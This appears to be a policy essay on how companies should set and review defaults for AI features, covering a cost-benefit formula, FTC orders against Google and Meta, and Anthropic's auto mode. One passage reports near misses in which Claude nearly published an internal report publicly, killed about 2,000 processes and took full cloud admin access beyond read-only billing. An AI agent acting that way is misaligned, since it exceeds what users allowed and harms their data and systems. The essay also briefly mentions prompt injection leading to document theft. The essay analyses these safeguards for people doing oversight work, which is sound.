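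People who keep a default behave as if changing it were costly, but Goldin and Reck (2020) point out in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that this cost may not be real. If it is real, the best default tends to be the one that the fewest people reject. If people just don't think about the setting, active choice is best. In one firm's pension data, active choice was best if the real cost was below about $160 for the median employee, which was 8 percent of the cost their behaviour implied.

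Changing an AI setting takes seconds once users know where it is, and the search engine experiment found that inattention mattered far more than effort. Both are reasons to favour active choice. Active choice is less attractive if users would choose badly, as they might if nobody has explained what the agent can do.

A company that knew what each user wanted could set a personal default instead of asking. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes software that predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85.1 percent accuracy overall and 94.4 percent accuracy for high-confidence predictions. At the higher rate, an assistant that made 100 predictions a week would get five or six wrong, and one of those errors could expose a medical record.

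Carroll and colleagues also assume a planner who wants what is best for people, whereas a company has other motives. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein argued that active choice probably works better when people distrust whoever sets the default. But in *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, he also warns that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic, because some would rather not.

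### A rule for comparing the two mistakes

If a feature is off, some people who would want it never find it. If it is on, some people who would refuse it never notice it. People who find the setting can correct either mistake, so the company mainly has to compare the people who don't. It should switch the feature on only if

*W* × *B* > *R* × *H* + *T*

where, over the same period, such as a year:

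- *W* is the number of people who would want the feature but never find it if it were off
- *B* is the average benefit to each of them, minus any harm the feature does them
- *R* is the number of people who would refuse the feature but never notice it if it were on
- *H* is the average expected harm to each of them
- *T* is the total expected harm to third parties, such as people whose details the agent sends to the wrong address.

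To estimate *W* and *R*, the company can explain the feature to a random sample of users and ask them to choose whether to turn it on. Suppose 40 percent say yes and 60 percent say no. If only 5 percent would have opted in on their own, *W* is 35 percent of users. If only 4 percent would have opted out, *R* is 56 percent. Even with no harm to third parties, *B* would then have to be more than 1.6 times *H* to justify turning the feature on by default.

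In a hypothetical example, an email service has a million users who have not chosen whether to turn its AI features on or off. One feature sorts incoming mail into folders, and a user can move a message back with a click. Another sends routine replies without asking, and nobody can unsend them. The figures are invented, and the dollar amounts include effects such as saved time and embarrassment.

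| Over one year | Sorting mail | Sending replies |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| *B* | $5 | $20 |
| *R* | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| *H* | $0.50 | $10 |
| *T* | $50,000 | $2 million |
| *W* × *B* | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| *R* × *H* + *T* | $100,000 | $3 million |
| Net result | $1.4 million gain | $3 million gain |
| Net result if harm is five times as common | $400,000 gain | $21 million loss |

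Sending replies looks like the better default under the first estimate but the worse one in the last row, partly because *B* also falls when the people who want the feature have more incidents.

For sorting, the answer depends mainly on how many people want the feature. The default would be worthwhile as long as *W* stayed above 20,000, and at the original *W*, even a large error about harm wouldn't change that. For replies, the answer depends mainly on the incident rate. An *H* of $10 could mean that 1 user in 1,000 loses $10,000 each year over a bad email, and the default stops being worthwhile at 1.5 in 1,000. In a year-long preview with 2,000 users, the company would expect two incidents at the lower rate and three at the higher one, so it couldn't tell which rate was correct. It should leave the feature off until it knows the rate much more precisely.

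We can use the same figures to work out when asking is worth users' time. If a question takes each user 20 seconds and their time is worth $20 an hour, asking a million people costs about $111,000. Suppose the people who would refuse the feature account for a quarter of the harm to third parties. Asking would then prevent $62,500 of harm from sorting, which is less than asking costs, but $1.5 million of harm from sending replies. If the incident rate were five times higher, asking wouldn't make the reply feature worthwhile, because even the people who said yes would be worse off.

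### Options between off and on

A company can ask for an active choice at first use, for example when the assistant drafts its first reply and the user can see what it would send. Carroll and colleagues describe a simplified pension form with a preselected savings rate and investments, which employees had only to accept. It raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with ordinary opt-in. An email service could likewise ask only whether the assistant may send replies, and choose cautious defaults for the details. Companies should save such questions for features on which users' preferences really differ, since Sunstein warns in *Deciding by Default* against requiring a choice about everything.

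Another option is to turn auto-approval on for low-risk actions only. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of reducing prompts and claims that only screening by risk combines low fatigue with high security. It found no product using this method in May 2026, but GitHub's assisted permissions now come close.

Yan's automated reviewer worked in much the same way. It allowed 8 of the 18 actions, all part of the task, and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 excessive ones. Users saw eight fewer prompts, with little or no loss of protection. However, harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as with the auditor's file. To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where a file's contents came from. It detected 89.2 percent of the violations in their tests.

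Turning a feature on only for new users spares existing users a surprise, and new users have no habits based on the old behaviour. But new users know the product least, and they soon become the majority. If a third of users leave each year and are replaced, 56 percent will have the new default after two years. This option makes sense when the main problem is the change itself, but it doesn't make an unreliable agent safer.

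A limit reduces the harm from each mistake but not the number of people who would have refused the feature. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of "Always Allow" that covers a set boundary instead of everything a tool can do, so a tired user who clicks it grants less access. Spending limits are cruder. In Yan's study, a $20 limit would have allowed the $12 insurance and blocked a $25 airport lounge pass, yet people who had to approve every action were about equally likely to refuse either one, apparently because many objected to the purchase itself, whatever the amount.

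With a time limit, the company could turn a feature on for 30 days and then off again unless the user asks to keep it. People who would like the feature get to try it, and those who never notice it are exposed to it for a month instead of years. That would work well for sorting mail but badly for sending replies, because the assistant could send a damaging email on the first day.

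## Reviewing a default change

The team that builds an email assistant usually also estimates how often it will send a bad reply, and the team may already have promised management more users. A review lets someone with no stake in the change check the estimates before the setting changes. But a company that reviews every new feature can still miss a default change, because the feature already exists and the change often involves no new code.

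### What companies review now

Meta's reviews are the easiest to study because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, requires them. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook, now Meta, must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any "new or modified product, service, or practice" that involves personal information.

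That clause doesn't mention defaults, but turning on memory for people who never chose it would change what Meta does with their conversations, which looks like a modified practice even if the code stays the same. Turning on auto-approval for an agent that deletes files might not count as one, since the clause covers only personal information.

If a change poses a material risk to privacy, Meta must also write a statement explaining how it will notify users, whether and how they will consent, and which safeguards it will use. The statement must explain why Meta rejected any other safeguards it knew of. A team that wanted an assistant to read old chats would therefore have to explain why it hadn't started with new ones.

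Meta conducted these reviews for an average of 1,200 products and features a month, according to its *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023). In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) put the number of risk and compliance reviews at tens of thousands a year. Twenty thousand a year would be 80 every working day.

In 2025, Meta began automating its risk assessments. It planned to automate up to 90 percent of them, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks them to.

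Meta told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions, though the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Rob Sherman explained in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that the system applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules about deleting data. According to Protti, by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on unfamiliar problems.

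A default change could do well under this system just because Meta has reviewed the feature before and the change looks routine. The questionnaire will distinguish it from a routine change only if it includes a question about how many of the people about to get the feature have chosen it.

Google is under an older FTC order, which normally runs until 2031. It requires Google to identify privacy risks in new and existing products and to test its safeguards regularly. Unlike Meta's order, it doesn't require a review before each change.

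Anthropic tested auto mode for several months before making it the default, but its announcement does not set a rule for future default changes. It is unclear how common such published evidence is. Microsoft released usage and satisfaction figures when it changed Agent Mode's default, and OpenAI has published tests that mostly measure the benefits of memory. Neither set of figures includes a rate of serious harm. Before relying on a separate review of a default change, an administrator should ask Microsoft or OpenAI whether it conducts one.

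### The orders against Google and Facebook

Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail on 9 February 2010. Gmail users could click "Sweet! Check out Buzz" or "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC alleged that some people who clicked "Nah" were still enrolled in parts of Buzz, and that clicking "Turn Off Buzz" didn't fully remove users. For people who joined, the contacts they emailed most became public by default. Thousands complained, and the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients and competitors.

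Google settled with the FTC in 2011. According to the agency's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), the company had to get users' express consent before changing a product in a way that would share their information with third parties contrary to its earlier statements. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

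One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, accepted the settlement but thought the consent rule was too broad because it covered "any" new sharing, however trivial, in every Google product. Beth Givens of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse thought it was too narrow and, in *Google Buzz Proposed Consent Order*, asked the FTC to require consent in situations that didn't involve third parties. The FTC made no changes, as EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011) reported.

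For AI features, Givens had the better argument. When Gemini builds a memory from someone's past chats, Google is using the information itself rather than sharing it, so the consent rule doesn't apply. Rosch noticed another gap in the rule. It compares new sharing with what Google told users when it collected their information, so if the privacy policy was vague enough, little new sharing would contradict it.

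Facebook's case was closer to a default change. In December 2009, the company made information public that some users may have set to private, such as their friends lists. According to the FTC, it neither warned them nor asked for their approval. An order that became final in 2012 required Facebook to get express consent before overriding people's privacy preferences.

The 2019 version of that rule applies when Facebook's sharing "materially exceeds" the limits in a user's privacy settings. The word "materially" addresses Rosch's worry about trivial changes. The rule's wording also seems to protect a restrictive setting even if the user didn't choose it. GitHub's administrators had no such protection when the meaning of a blank policy changed from "off" to "on".

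Neither order stopped further violations. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC said it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser with cookies despite telling them it wouldn't. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its order. Among other things, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook's data policy suggested people would have to opt in to facial recognition, when it was on by default for tens of millions of them. Anyone who compared the policy with a few accounts could have found the contradiction.

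The outside assessments were also weaker than they sounded. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that Google's assessments covered seven vague points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The assessors relied on what management told them. A security expert quoted by Gray compared a similar certification to letting a company design its own high-jump bar and then certifying that the company had cleared it.

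The 2019 order told Facebook's assessor to gather facts independently instead of relying mainly on management. This seems to have helped. The FTC said in 2023 that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses, and it proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed that the problems were fixed. Meta replied that it had complied with the order and that the first assessment had called its programme "appropriately comprehensive" while suggesting improvements.

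Meta then went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The US government was still opposing Meta's attempt in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The parties have spent three years arguing over who may impose strict conditions, and such conditions are not much use to users in the meantime.

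Regulators can also set a default themselves. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case brought by nearly every US state and territory. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* that the terms include blocking notifications to under-18s overnight by default. When a regulator sets the default, a company has less room to persuade reviewers to approve a different one. But the regulator has to know the right default in advance, which is easier for overnight notifications than for an agent that the company updates every month.

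### Europe's secure-by-default duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and internet-connected devices sold in the EU. It came into force on 10 December 2024, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027 (dates from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

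One of its requirements, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), is that products come with a "secure by default configuration", although a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The manufacturer must also assess the product's cybersecurity risks.

An agent that runs every command unchecked would be hard to defend as a secure default. Auto mode is less clear-cut. Anthropic could argue that its classifier is more secure than prompts that people approve without reading, while a critic could reply that an agent shouldn't run risky commands without a person's approval. The phrase "secure by default" doesn't settle that dispute, so both sides would need evidence about how many harmful actions get through.

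The duty also fits some default changes awkwardly. It concerns how a product is configured when a company makes it available, and it is less clear how it applies when an update switches something on two years later, or when the assistant runs entirely on the company's servers. Security is only part of the problem, because a memory feature that is secure against attackers could still bring up a user's divorce at the wrong moment.

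### Why a default change may need its own review

The simplest reason to review a default change is the number of people it can affect. In the earlier illustration, a default change exposed about 19 times as many people to a feature. Neither of the FTC's early cases proves this point by itself, because Buzz was a new product as well as a new default. But Facebook's facial recognition setting shows how many people can have a feature on without having chosen it.

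The new users also differ from the people the company tested the feature on. When Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, it said that it had used its earlier findings to strengthen the mode across its products and that the published data were specifically for Claude Code.

Anthropic's near misses suggest why that matters. Its classifier stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. It also stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 units of running software, and from taking full administrative control of a cloud account when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. Someone who uses a Claude app to deal with a landlord or a tax return will have different accidents from a software company's, and the published tests don't measure how many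 of those the classifier would catch. Anthropic may have run further tests, but a separate review would have required it to produce them.

Once a feature is on by default, many users will also have it without having agreed to it. A review of the opt-in version had no reason to consider these users.

A reviewer should compare a new default with the last version that had a full review or the last one users actively chose, whichever is older. The strongest reason is that a comparison with last month's version misses harm that builds up in small steps. Suppose a company allows any change that raises expected harm by no more than 20 percent. Five changes that each raise it by 15 percent would all pass, but together they would double it (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). ChatGPT's memory grew in small steps, from a list of notes to a summary of everything the user had discussed.

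### What could go wrong with a separate review

When a company turns on by default a feature it has already reviewed, most of that review still holds. It doesn't need to repeat a check for weak encryption, for example, just because more people have the feature on. But a company can change how an old feature affects people without rebuilding it. Meta launched AI features across its apps in September 2023 and announced two years later that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025) argued in a letter to the FTC that Meta had to assess the risks of this practice under its FTC order. A company changing a default should likewise reassess the parts of its review that depend on who has the feature on.

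The worry that reviews become a formality is better supported, including by Gray's account of the Google assessments. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He also pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. According to NPR, Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch.

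A review would work better if the decision belonged to someone who has no usage target, and if that person had to try the product. Adding a box to a questionnaire wouldn't fix the problem. Gray contrasts checking that a company has a password policy with trying to set up an account with a weak password. At Google, a tester who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" and then checked what had happened to the account could have found one of the main faults in Buzz before its release.

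People can't think hard about 80 changes a day, but few of those changes will turn on an autonomy feature for users who didn't ask for it. Anthropic changed auto mode's default several times in 2026, and even a small team could manage that many reviews.

Delaying a change that makes people safer can do harm. Suppose the users about to move to auto mode face 100 dangerous commands a week in total. If they catch as few as Anthropic's paid testers did, and the classifier misses 11 percent, a four-week delay lets through about 300 more dangerous commands. If they catch 60 percent and the classifier misses 17 percent, the delay lets through 92 more. A company should count those extra commands as a downside of the review.

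A review can also improve the feature. Apollo Research's pilot tests of auto mode took two weeks, according to Anthropic, and the fixes that followed cut the share of attacks the classifier missed from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. That improvement justified two weeks of testing. If a change only adds protection, such as running the classifier on commands the user has already allowed, the company can release it before reviewing it.

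The last and most awkward objection is that if a default change triggers a review but a launch with the feature already on doesn't, teams will launch with it on. Microsoft planned to release Recall that way, and GitHub's agent mode for code editors was on before administrators had a policy for it. There is no evidence that either company was avoiding a review, but it would be foolish to reward launching with a feature on.

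A feature needs the review if it will be on for people who haven't chosen it, whether that happens at launch, in a later update, or because the company has merged two settings. Teams then can't avoid the review by skipping the opt-in stage, and a team that starts with a preview will have better evidence to give reviewers.

### What the review should contain

The review should start with one sentence about what the AI will do after the change that it didn't do before. If the team can't write that sentence without the product's name or a word like "smarter", they probably haven't decided what they are changing. The sentence can later become the heading of the notice to users.

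The reviewer also needs to know how many people have the feature now, how many will have it after the change, and how many of those ever made a choice about it. The evidence should come from people like those who will be added. Employers can sometimes supply it. For example, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. Because their employer chose for them, these employees are a better guide to ordinary users than volunteers are, although they all work for the same company.

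The reviewer should then ask for the worst irreversible outcome, even if it is unlikely, and for a comparison with what people would actually do without the change. Anthropic made the right comparison when it tested auto mode against people who mostly click "approve", not against a perfectly careful reviewer. The reviewer should also include the estimate of benefits and harms from the previous section, leaving out the company's revenue.

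To test the notice and the opt-out, someone should receive the notice, turn the feature off, and check that it has stopped. The reviewer should also confirm what happens to earlier choices, including choices about a narrower version of the feature.

Finally, the company has to decide in advance what would make it reverse the change, because a team with rising usage figures will find reasons to wait. Suppose it expects 10 serious incidents in the first month and agrees to switch the feature off again if the count reaches 17. If its estimate is right, bad luck would trigger the reversal about 3 percent of the time. If the true rate is twice as high, the count would reach 17 about 78 percent of the time.

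A threshold on the number of incidents doesn't work for very rare harms. If a company expects one incident and sets the threshold at four, the false-alarm rate is about 2 percent, but the company would detect a doubling of the incident rate only 14 percent of the time. It would do better to track something more frequent, such as how often users undo what the agent did, or to pause the rollout after a single serious case.

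The company should also define what reversing the default means. It should switch the feature off for people who never chose it and leave it on for those who chose to keep it. If the feature is memory, the company should also delete what the assistant saved about the first group while the feature was on by default.

The table applies these questions to two changes that companies have made and one that Microsoft has not made.

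| | ChatGPT uses all past chats (April 2025) | Auto mode in Claude Code (August 2026) | Agent features in Windows, if Microsoft turned them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change in one sentence | ChatGPT will use anything you have told it before, including in old chats | Claude will run most commands without asking, and an automated check will try to block risky ones | AI agents will be able to work in the background on this PC and ask to use your files |
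| Who has it, before and after | Before: no ordinary users. After: subscribers outside Europe with memory on, whether or not they had chosen it | Before: people who chose it, or whose administrator did. After: also subscribers with no saved default | Before: testers whose administrator turned it on. After: everyone with an account on the PC |
| Evidence to ask for | A trial with random subscribers who had never opened the memory setting | Serious harm per task among users assigned to each mode at random | A trial with families and small offices that share a PC |
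| Worst irreversible outcome | A private matter appears in something the user sends to someone else | Claude destroys live data or publishes a secret | Hidden instructions make an agent send out private documents |
| Realistic alternative | Start with new chats and let users add old ones | Prompts that people mostly approve, or a classifier combined with a sandbox | Ask when someone first starts an agent |
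| Notice and exit | A prompt before ChatGPT reads old chats, with a way to exclude them | A notice that warns about live systems, and a quick way to change modes | A notice and an off switch for each person, not just the administrator |
| Earlier choices | "Off" stays off; "on" counts only if the user chose it | Saved modes and specific deny rules stay | A PC where someone has turned the feature off stays off |
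| When to reverse | People in the trial can't permanently remove a wrong fact | Serious harm is clearly more common than in the group still answering prompts | One confirmed theft of documents pauses the rollout |

By this standard, OpenAI should have left old chats out until the user added them, since that would have kept much of the benefit for new conversations. Auto mode meets the standard for ordinary coding, but Anthropic should have kept permission prompts on by default for live systems, where it already recommends that people review Claude's actions.

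The Windows features would fail this review for now. Microsoft lists a fault that keeps the computer from sleeping while a Copilot conversation is active. Testers can work around it, but it would drain many laptop batteries if the features were on by default. Microsoft also says that an agent's permissions should be specific and "time bound", but "Allow Always" covers six folders with no end date. Microsoft should fix that before it considers a new default.

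### Changes that don't need a review

Rosch's complaint about "any change" also applies to companies' own rules, because reviewers will soon stop reading if every adjustment to an AI feature needs a full review.

Reviewers can sort most default changes by asking whether the change lets the AI read or keep more information about anyone, and whether it removes a point at which a person or an automated check could have stopped an action. If it does neither, a dated note of the old and new settings is enough. Examples include a redesigned menu, a new button that does nothing until someone clicks it, and a feature that suggests the user's next message from text already on the screen. Most changes that give the AI less freedom also need only a note, although the company should warn people who rely on what it is removing.

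If either answer is yes, but the user can easily undo the result and it affects nobody else, a short review will do. Sorting email into folders is an example. The team would write the one-sentence description, test the off switch, and set a threshold for reversal, which should take a day or two.

Everything else needs the full review, including a change that looks small but widens an earlier one. If a memory feature has had four minor extensions since its last full review, the reviewer can use the dated notes to see all four and judge them together with the fifth.
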